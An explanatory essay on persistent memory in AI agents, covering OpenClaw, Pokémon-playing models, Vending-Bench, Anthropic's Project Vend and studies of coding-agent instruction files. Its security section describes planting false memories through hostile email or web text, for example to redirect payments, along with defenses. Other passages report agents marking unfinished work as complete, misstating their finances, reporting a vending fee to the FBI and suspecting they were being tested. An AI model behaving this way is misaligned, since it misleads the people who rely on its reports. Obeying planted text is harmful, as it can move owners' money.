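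The idea behind OpenClaw has been more successful than the program itself. Microsoft and Nvidia have built products on OpenClaw's code. Meta has admitted that OpenClaw strongly inspired its agent Muse, but maintains that it wrote Muse from scratch. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reports that even some of Muse's files resemble OpenClaw's. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations on their own cloud computers. Since October some users have been able to text their dot, which has the same memory over text as in the ChatGPT app (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026)).

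### How much memory had to do with it

Memory was probably not OpenClaw's main attraction. When the program took off in January 2026, ChatGPT had already been using past chats for nine months. ChatGPT also needed no installation, while OpenClaw took considerable technical skill to set up and had worse memory. According to 虎嗅网, the early version broke down when the context grew too long, and users had to explain their background again every few days. People put up with these problems because the agent could carry out tasks for them.

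Auto-GPT had memory, tools and a burst of popularity like OpenClaw's in 2023, but its agents got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up large bills. O'Reilly argues that OpenClaw's critical advantage was better models, which could recover from errors and carry out plans with many steps. If one missing piece arrived in late 2025, it was a model that could use the other parts, none of which was new. Programmers had been building persistent memory for years, scheduled tasks are decades old, and the messaging apps already let outside software connect to them.

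OpenClaw's loss of users also suggests that access to good models mattered. Most owners ran it on Claude. In early April Anthropic stopped covering such use under its subscriptions, and people who switched to paying by the token saw their costs roughly double. Visits halved that month. But interest had already started to fall in March, so the price increase can't explain the whole decline. Memory can't explain it either, since it was improving, if anything. Hermes Agent, the rival that overtook OpenClaw in new stars, advertised a four-layer memory, but also easier installation and built-in protection against dangerous commands.

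Memory still matters. An agent that forgot its owner's clients every night would send useless drafts the next morning, however capable its model. Explaining things every few days is also much better than explaining them every time. Most likely, OpenClaw needed some memory to be useful at all, a few text files supplied enough of it, and the rest of its appeal came from better models and the ability to act. One could test this by giving some owners an agent that erases its files each night and seeing how many still use it after a month.

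### False memories from outside

An agent that reads email and web pages will sometimes come across text that somebody wrote to mislead it. Without persistent memory, the harm usually ends with the session. If the agent saves a false claim as a fact, the claim can affect every later session, even after everyone has forgotten where it came from. For the billing agent, the false claim might be about where a client's payments should go.

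The main defense is to record the source of each memory and to treat outside text differently from what the owner said. OpenClaw marks files that come from untrusted sources and doesn't load them automatically. Its background process also doesn't promote untrusted material to long-term memory, and it logs its changes for the owner to review. These measures depend on the software labeling sources correctly. The project also warns that a note such as "ask before paying" preserves an instruction but can't enforce it. Enforcement requires separate approval settings, so that even an agent with a false memory can't move money without approval.

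Attacks succeed much more often against some models than others. In a test published by the project and reported by 虎嗅网, attackers made 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios to get an agent to do something harmful without the user noticing. They succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attempts weren't limited to planting memories.

Most of OpenClaw's known security problems came from its wide access. Researchers found 135,000 copies exposed to the internet, including more than 15,000 that would have let an attacker run code on them. They also found over 800 malicious add-ons in its marketplace, O'Reilly reports. Memory adds to these risks mainly by making the effects of a successful attack last.

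### Preferences and the knowledge a job requires

OpenAI's announcement gives the examples of a vegetarian's meals, a photographer's equipment and a traveler who needs strong air conditioning. In some jobs, such as editing Patel's videos, knowing one person's preferences is much of the work, but many of those preferences are harder to write down than the ones in OpenAI's examples.

Billing depends much less on the bookkeeper's tastes. The agent needs facts about other people, such as the studio's currency and tax number, and about the state of the work, such as which invoices have gone out and which payments are late. It also needs to know what it may do. A note like "Don't chase the studio in August" is useful only if the agent also knows who decided this and whether it still holds next year. OpenClaw recommends saving such conditions with the note, including when it expires and what would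 allow the agent to act. Of OpenClaw's files, only USER.md is mainly about the owner. A ChatGPT-style profile can include some of the other information, since it covers projects as well as hobbies, but a prose summary that a background process keeps rewriting is a poor place for a list of unpaid invoices.

An office also needs shared knowledge. When a ChatGPT user shares a document, colleagues can't see that user's memory, which protects privacy but makes it harder for someone else to take over the work. OpenClaw 2.0 tries to solve this with shared sessions, which let a colleague take over a task with its full context. With a personal assistant, the firm still has to write the studio's currency in a client file that everyone can read. Otherwise, the first invoice after the bookkeeper goes on vacation may be in dollars again.

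## Agents playing Pokémon and running shops

When a personal assistant fails, outsiders can rarely tell whether forgetting was the cause. Since early 2025, however, several developers have had agents play video games or run small shops for weeks at a time and have published what happened. Outsiders can use the logs and video streams to investigate whether forgetting caused a particular failure.

### How a model plays Pokémon

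Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical children's games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures for battle and collects eight badges before facing the final opponents. A person can finish either game in a few dozen hours.

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red. At each step the harness takes a screenshot, reads some of the game's state from the emulator and sends both to the model, which replies with the buttons to press. According to a podcast summary on the site Summify, the model also gets the last 30 messages and up to 8,000 tokens of its own notes, known as the knowledge base. When the message history is full, the harness compacts it into a summary.

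If each action takes two messages, the model writes a new summary about every 15 actions, or more than 2,300 times in 35,000 actions. Over that many summaries, a detail would probably be lost even if each summary were very likely to keep it, so anything the model will need much later must go into the knowledge base. The blogger Liu reports that Anthropic instructs the model to rely on these notes and not on what it already knows about the game. The harness loads the notes at every step, so the agent doesn't have to search for them, and the only ways left for this memory to fail are that the agent doesn't write a note or doesn't act on it.

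In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), a software engineer with no ties to Google describes a similar project, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays Pokémon Blue. His harness gives the model much more help, including a map of the places it has explored, with labels for individual squares.

| Model | Game | Progress | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Red | Second town | 14,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | 3 badges | 35,000 |
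| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | Finished | 106,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | Finished | 36,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | 8 badges, then stuck near the end | 230,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | 3 badges | 14,000 |

Gemini's first run took 816 hours and its second took 406. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better with more time, and in another run it still had three badges after 200,000 actions. Most of Gemini's lead over Claude in 2025 came from its harness, which the engineer kept improving as he watched. *Continual Harness* reports that, with more such refinement, Gemini later finished a harder version of another Pokémon game and completed a third without losing a battle.

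### Lost in Mt. Moon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had great trouble with Mt. Moon, a cave on the way to the second badge. On one run it escaped by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center outside. According to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, the model then wrongly concluded that it had made it through the cave and deleted all its notes on it. It lost notes it still needed only because it had misjudged where it was. More storage or better search wouldn't have helped, though a backup would have.

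Other failures had little to do with memory. One promising run ended in an endless loop because Claude didn't realize it had to talk to a character named Bill before the story could continue. Opus 4.5 walked past the Gold Teeth, an item that players must trade for the ability to push boulders. Much later, it realized that it needed this ability to cross the last cave, and it went back.

Misreading the screen caused trouble throughout, and the damage can last when the model writes its mistake down. One of Opus 4.6's notes records that a wall is solid along twenty squares and marks this as confirmed. The note saves hours of bumping into the wall if it is correct, but if the model misread a screenshot, every later session could miss the only exit, and the agent will probably never discover the mistake because it now avoids the wall. The billing agent could get stuck the same way if it wrongly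 noted that the studio had paid an invoice, because it would stop checking for the payment.

Even accurate records can mislead an agent. After Gemini finished its first run, the engineer left the game running, and the agent got lost in Mt. Moon. It had already explored the cave, so the map no longer had blank areas to guide it toward the exit.

### The same folder in better hands

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes that two models wrote in a memory folder during their first 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 31 files, mostly recording what the game's characters said. Two were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories, including one with lessons it had learned from its own mistakes. One lesson was to defeat a certain opponent before it can use its sleep attack.

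Opus 4.6 clearly wrote better notes, and it had three badges while the older model was still in the second town. But it also saw and planned better, so its notes may explain only part of its lead. Slow progress may also have made the older model's notes worse, because a player stuck in the second town has few battles to learn from and plenty of time to write down conversations.

In 2026 a Claude model finished Pokémon Red, after more than a year of attempts by successive versions. The models had gradually improved in areas including memory, navigation and dropping plans that weren't working, and the harness had gained features such as saving screenshots. That June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Earlier models had struggled with that game even when the harness gave them maps and information about the game's state.

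Some of Fable 5's knowledge of the game evidently came from walkthroughs it read in training. The blogger qingze, who repeated the test, found that the model wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game first showed it, and attributes half of its fluent play to the walkthroughs. That knowledge would have reduced its need for notes, but an agent working in the bookkeeper's office would have no published guide to rely on.

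### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a duller job that requires little vision. The two founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, wanted a task with easy individual steps, so that failures would reveal trouble staying coherent over a long run. They cite John Schulman, who suggested in 2024 that long-term coherence was the missing piece.

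The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that has a daily fee of $2. It researches products on the web, emails wholesalers, waits for deliveries, has a second agent stock the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Its context window holds only the latest 30,000 tokens. For anything older, it has a scratchpad, a store of labeled entries and a database that it can search by meaning. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

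Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person do the job for five hours. The last two columns of the table give the average number of simulated days before sales stopped for good and before the context window filled up.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until window was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
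| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person. In its best run it detected that sales rose on weekends, but in its worst run it sold nothing. An employer would find such uneven results harder to accept than a mediocre average.

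### Did a full window cause the breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the breakdowns didn't come from memory limits. They point out that the last two columns of the table have a correlation of only 0.167, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window had filled up.

The correlation is weak evidence because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, it rises to 0.81. That model's average and worst results are identical, down to the number of items sold, so its row probably reflects a single run. Even the higher figure doesn't show that full windows caused the breakdowns. A model that writes a lot each day fills its window and uses up its 2,000 messages in fewer simulated days, so the two columns would tend to rise and fall together anyway.

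The timing also fits more than one explanation. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after the context window was full. The input had stopped growing by then, which counts against the idea that its growth confused them. But the software starts dropping old messages once the window is full, so an agent that failed because of forgetting would fail at that point or later.

The logs are better evidence, and they support Backlund and Petersson. Most breakdowns began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods arrived later in the day. When the attempt failed, a person would have waited a few hours or checked the storage room again, but the agents decided that something had gone badly wrong. They had the email and had understood the date, so this was a failure of judgment.

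The agents' reactions were sometimes extreme. Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business was closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded that a supplier pay more than $30,000 within one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro said it was almost out of money when it still had about half of its initial balance. By then, much of each agent's context window presumably consisted of its own alarmed messages, which would have made the false belief look well supported. These agents might have done better if they had forgotten the previous week. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover from one such episode after noticing the date on an old email.

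In the window-size experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of recent history than with 10,000, which also counts against a simple lack of memory as the explanation. However, the model was small, and there were only five runs per setting, with large differences between runs. Backlund and Petersson didn't test the agents without their note-taking tools, so the value of the notes is unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scratchpad may have helped little, since the model wrote a long summary there every day and never read any of them, though writing them may have helped it think.

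### A year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the job longer and harder. The simulation lasts a year, some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Agents also get better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. They need these because the context window holds about 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 60 to 100 million they produce in a run, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

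The best models now get through the year without breaking down. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) listed average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The best score has risen almost linearly, by about $822 a month. Since the models use the same tools, the gains must come mostly from the models.

The leading models work at a steady pace all year and are good at getting low prices from suppliers, but they still forget things. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the correct one was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Evidently an agent can misremember prices and still make a good profit. But Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000,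 four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

Anthropic's most capable public models do surprisingly badly. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, less than half of Opus 5's average. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 suspected it was being tested, recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, and suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its memory, and perhaps also about how it would run a real shop.

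### Anthropic's lunchroom shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that Claudius could search the web, set prices, talk to customers on Slack and keep notes.

Claudius lost money, and its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than it paid for them. It also announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then brought them back within days. It may have forgotten its decision, but it may also have given in again to its customers, who were Anthropic employees and enjoyed talking it into bad deals. Anthropic thought many of the mistakes came from a lack of clear instructions and easy-to-use business tools.

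Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes the second phase, in which newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius got a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, as well as reminders, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its inventory list now always showed what it had paid for each item, so it didn't need to remember or look up the cost. Printing each client's currency on the invoice template would help the billing agent in much the same way.

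Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic lists making Claudius follow procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Anthropic compares such checklists to institutional memory, because they help employees avoid familiar mistakes. Unlike the agent's own notes, however, the checklists were written by people, and Claudius was instructed to follow them.

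Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, another agent named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. A separate agent for custom merchandise did better, partly because it let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Better instructions reduced unwise discounts, and the staff had begun to tire of haggling.

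The remaining problems were mostly about judgment. Claudius and Cash nearly signed an onion futures contract, which a 1958 law forbids. Claudius also accepted, without evidence, one employee's claim about how a whole department had voted. Anthropic says many such mistakes happened because the models were trained to be helpful and so acted like a friend who wants to be nice. Futurism reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried the system with $1,000, it bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish and ended in financial ruin.

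Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where they interviewed and hired people (AI Engineer, 2026). On November 30, 2026, it started a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page lists two sales and a loss of $503 for a service that prints funeral programs. We can learn almost nothing about memory from these losses, because few new businesses make a profit in three days and an agent has little time to forget anything.

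### Better models or better notes

If a newer model succeeds with the same memory tools, the older model was limited by how it used them or by something else, such as its vision, and not by the lack of a place to keep information. If the same model does better with a better memory, its old memory was at least part of the problem. Four of the six comparisons in the table changed only the model or only the memory, and just two of those four changed the memory.

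| Comparison | New model? | New memory or tools? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Pokémon | Yes | No | Second town, then 3 badges |
| Successive models on Vending-Bench 2 | Yes | No | Best score up about $822 a month |
| GPT-4o mini with 10,000 to 60,000 tokens | No | Yes | Worse with more |
| Sonnet 4.5 with and without a memory folder | No | Yes | 67.2 and 60.4 percent correct |
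| Gemini's two runs of Pokémon Blue | Yes | Yes | 816 hours, then 406 |
| Project Vend's two phases | Yes | Yes | Losses, then mostly profits |

In the test of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 on difficult research questions, the folder improved the score by less than 7 percentage points. The largest improvements in the table come from comparisons in which the model changed, and a new model brings better judgment and perception as well as better use of notes. These causes can't be separated in Project Vend, because Anthropic replaced the model while adding the tools.

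The most informative experiment used Slay the Spire, a card game. Anthropic had Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 play it with and without persistent files, and found that the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. The announcement doesn't give the scores, but as a made-up example, suppose Opus 4.8 scores 20 without files and 24 with them, while Fable 5 scores 30 without and 42 with. Of the 22 points between the lowest and highest scores, 10 come from changing only the model and 4 from adding only the files. The other 8 appear only when the better model also has files, so they can't be credited to either change alone.

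In Slay the Spire, the value of the same files depended heavily on the model using them. This complicates the argument that memory is a missing piece developers can add to an otherwise finished agent. An office that saw little benefit from giving its agent a notes folder in 2025 might get much more from the same folder after a model upgrade.

It is unclear whether older models mainly wrote bad notes or used good notes badly. Starting Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Pokémon with Opus 4.6's notes would help settle this. If it quickly reached the third badge, its own note-taking was probably the main problem. If it stayed in the second town, the problem was in reading the notes, seeing the screen or planning.

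Any answer may apply only to the models tested. Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic built a harness that cleared the window. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets no longer helped.

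## Coding agents that keep notes between sessions

A coding agent has much more to go on than an agent playing Pokémon, which has little besides the screen and its own notes. The program is a detailed written record, and programmers usually keep every past version with a short explanation of each change. People use agents most for software work, and coding agents' memory consists mainly of plain text files. Several companies recommend such files, and researchers have begun to test whether they help.

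### What an agent reads first

Claude Code loads two kinds of notes at the start of each session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. One is CLAUDE.md, a file people write with instructions such as the command that runs the tests. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice or when users repeat an earlier correction. It also suggests keeping the file under 200 lines, because the model follows longer files less reliably. Many other coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md for the same purpose.

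Claude writes the other notes itself, through a feature called auto memory. Claude saves users' preferences and corrections, decisions and deadlines, and where to find things outside the project, such as a list of reported bugs. An index file lists these notes, one per line, and the harness loads up to 200 lines of the index. Claude opens a note only when it seems relevant, so it can still miss one it needs. The notes also stay on one computer, so a colleague's agent won't have them.

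Everything else is in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history of changes. Repositories often contain thousands of files, too many to load in advance, so the agent searches them and reads what looks relevant. It can also look up when someone changed a line and the reason they gave.

As with OpenClaw, notes can't guarantee that the agent follows a rule. For steps that must happen every time, Anthropic recommends hooks, which are small programs that the harness runs at fixed points regardless of what the model decides.

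### One bug, two sessions

Suppose the billing firm has its own invoicing program, and some of the studio's invoices are a cent off. On Monday a programmer asks an agent to fix them. The agent finds that the program rounds the tax on each line of an invoice when it should round only the total. It corrects the calculation, but the tests fail because they need a database that isn't running, and the programmer explains how to start it. She also tells the agent to keep the old rounding in the export for the firm's accountants, whose software rejects anything else. By the time she goes home, the agent has fixed the invoices but not the credit notes.

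On Tuesday, an agent without notes finds Monday's change in the version history and soon sees that the credit notes still round the old way. The tests fail again, and the agent spends ten minutes working out that the database is missing. Then it notices that the accountants' export also rounds line by line, which looks like the same bug, so it changes that too. The tests pass because none of them covers the export, and the accountants' software rejects the next file.

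Three lines written on Monday would have prevented this:

- Credit notes still to do.
- Start the database before running the tests.
- Don't change the rounding in the accountants' export, because their software rejects anything else.

The reminder about credit notes saves the agent a minute, and the one about the database saves ten. The agent could have worked out both for itself, but it couldn't have understood the export from the code alone.

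### Clearing old text and saving notes

In September 2025 Anthropic released its memory tool, which lets an agent keep notes in a folder, together with a feature called context editing. When the context window is nearly full, context editing deletes old tool results, such as the text of a file the agent read an hour ago. Unlike compaction, it leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that context editing alone improved performance by 29 percent over the baseline on the company's own set of difficult search tasks. Context editing and the memory tool together improved it by 39 percent. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from removing text, and adding the memory tool raised the score by roughly 8 percent over context editing alone. The announcement gives no figure for the memory tool alone, which might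 have helped more without context editing, when the context window was still full of old results.

In another test, with 100 rounds of web searches, context editing cut token use by 84 percent and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overrun their context window. Neither test involved programming, and both seem to measure how well an agent completes one long task rather than how much it gains from remembering work from earlier sessions.

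### Engineers working in shifts

A large program can take an agent many sessions to build. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5 would fall short if given only a brief request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that much of the program already worked, and declare the job done. Compaction didn't solve either problem, partly because the summaries weren't always clear.

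Anthropic's solution is to have the agent keep records like those of a well-run software team. In the first session, the model writes a setup script for the program, a progress file and a list of features. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing, with steps for checking each one. Every later session starts with a fresh context window, so the agent reads the progress file and version history to learn the state of the work. It then builds one feature, leaves the code in working order and updates the notes.

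The list makes it harder for an agent to stop early, since a new session might find 150 features still marked as failing. Anthropic's team chose JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a list in that format, according to AI Engineer (2026). But a wrong entry can mislead every later session. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's work, notes that agents often marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish. The next session has no reason to look at such a feature again, just as the Pokémon player had no reason to test a wall it had marked as solid.

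By March 2026, Anthropic had changed much of this design. Opus 4.5 no longer needed the fresh sessions, and with Opus 4.6 the engineer in charge also dropped the rule of building one feature at a time. He kept an agent that turns a short request into a detailed plan and another that clicks through the finished program looking for bugs. In an earlier comparison using Opus 4.5, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness, with its planner and tester, built a working version at more than 20 times the cost.

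Within a single long job, then, better models have made some of the notes and procedures unnecessary, and much of what remains useful is planning and checking. But a better model would still need the note about the accountants' export, because it would have no other way to find out what their software accepts.

### Tidying notes between sessions

Notes accumulate, repeat each other and go out of date. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes it as a background job that reads the existing notes and up to 100 past sessions. It then writes a new set of notes without the duplicates and outdated entries, and leaves the originals intact. Because it reads many sessions together, it can find patterns that don't show up in any one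 of them, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that Harvey, a company that uses the service for legal work, saw its agents' completion rate rise about sixfold in its tests with dreaming. The agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. Since no rate can exceed 100 percent, theirs must have started at about 17 percent or lower. A few recurring obstacles were probably stopping most attempts, so notes on how to avoid them helped with many tasks. We would expect this kind of jump if persistent memory is what agents are missing. However, the result comes from a customer's own tests, and Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or say how many there were.

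OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also carry notes between conversations. OpenAI's *Memories* says these can cover preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, but advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documentation. Vaughan (2026), in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*, lists settings that make Codex wait until a conversation has been idle for six hours before it extracts notes, and drop notes that have gone unused for 30 days. The 30-day limit suits yearly deadlines even less than OpenClaw's rules do. Maintaining memories also uses up part of a subscription's allowance. Vaughan mentions a user who found that Chronicle, a related feature that builds memories from what is on the screen, had written 572 summaries in the background and used 16 percent of a five-hour allowance.

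Anthropic has also narrowed what its coding agent saves. In April 2026, Anthropic still described auto memory as a place for build commands and debugging insights. By September, the documentation said Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, including the program's structure, file locations and past fixes. An experiment published in February 2026 suggests why leaving out such details makes sense.

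### Testing the instruction files

More than 60,000 public repositories contain an instruction file for agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They gave coding agents the same tasks with no instruction file, with a file a model wrote using the agent's built-in command, and with the file the project's developers wrote.

The projects in SWE-bench, a standard test of coding agents, had no instruction files of their own. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore built a new test from 12 less popular Python projects. They drew 138 tasks, including bug fixes and new features, from 5,694 changes that programmers had proposed. For each task, a model wrote a detailed description and tests to check the solution, and the researchers reviewed both. Each agent tried each task once and succeeded only if all the tests passed.

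| | Success: no file | Success: machine-written | Success: human-written | Cost: no file | Cost: machine-written | Cost: human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
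| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% | – | +23% | +19% |

Machine-written files slightly lowered the average success rate, and human-written files slightly raised it. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference of about four points between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). On 300 SWE-bench tasks, the average success rate was 48.3 percent with machine-written files and 48.8 percent without a file, and the machine-written files raised the cost by 20 percent.

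Human-written files raised success by 2.4 points, with a p-value of 0.21. That implies a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. These results therefore don't prove that the files are useless. But even a gain of 6 points, though worth having, would be modest.

Reading the files accounts for little of the extra cost. The average human-written file had 641 words, about 850 tokens. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, sending that many tokens once and then rereading them from the cache over 45 steps would cost about 1.4 cents. Sonnet 4.5's cost rose by 15 cents, mostly because the agent did more work. With instruction files, agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files. GPT-5.2 also used 20 percent more reasoning tokens with human-written files. When the researchers removed the testing instructions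 from machine-written files, GPT-5.2's cost fell from 47 to 37 cents per task, with no significant change in success.

The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a tool for installing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But an instruction helps only if it is relevant to the task. Most files also included an overview of the repository, but it didn't help agents reach the right code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to reach it, partly because it searched for instruction files that were already in its context window.

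Not all studies find higher costs. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which instruction files made OpenAI's coding agents more efficient, although that study didn't control for how the agents received the files.

### Projects that already explain themselves

A well-documented project already contains much of what an instruction file would tell an agent. To see how much this mattered, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write the instruction file, deleted the project's documentation and example code, and then ran three of the four agents again. The model-written files now improved performance by 2.7 percent on average and did better than human-written ones. A summary of the documentation evidently helps a little when the documentation itself is missing. Repositories without documentation are common, which may explain why many programmers report that the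 files help.

The test probably understates the value of notes in other ways. Models have seen a lot of Python in training, so they need less help with it than with a rare language. The tasks were also independent, so no agent had to remember a decision from an earlier session. Grading checked only whether the code worked, so an agent that ignored the team's naming rules could still get full marks.

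However, the researchers removed the history of changes, so the agents couldn't look up the reasons for past decisions. In a normal repository, the agents would have needed notes less.

The detailed task descriptions may have mattered most. To check this, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57 to 71 percent and Qwen3's from 30 to 47 percent. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct solution, and although it was told not to reveal it, the gain is probably larger than an ordinary colleague's explanation would bring. Still, the gain is several times larger than any average gain from an instruction file. Agents seem to need information about their current task much more than general information about the project. Good notes from Monday's session would provide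 that task information on Tuesday, but the experiment didn't test such notes.

### What experienced developers know

Programmers who have worked on a project for years know a lot about it that nobody has written down. In the METR trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 such programmers, who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. The repositories averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

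The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, one of which was that the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. One developer said that it often behaved like a new contributor and edited the wrong place in the code. Another said the model didn't know that one line had to stay because of an odd case involving old data, and that this was "very hard to give as [context to the model]". That line has the same problem as the accountants' export, but a better model could find the right place to edit by reading more of the code.

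The developers also lost more time to AI on tasks they knew well. This fits METR's comparison of maintainers with outside contractors, but it doesn't show that notes would have helped, because people who can do a task from memory have little to gain from any assistant, even one with a good memory. The other explanations with some support were the size and complexity of the repositories, the developers' excessive optimism, and the AI's unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions). The trial didn't compare agents with and without written notes, so it can't show how much of the lost time came from missing knowledge.

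METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original group. METR (2026) reports that those ten now took 18 percent less time when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI 2 hours and him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026)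 estimates a speedup of 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that deliberately favor AI.

The original developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it within a year. They still knew far more about their projects than the agents did, so that gap in knowledge can't have ruled out a benefit. Models, tools and note files all improved over the same period, and the developers had more practice with AI, so the trials can't separate the effects of these changes.

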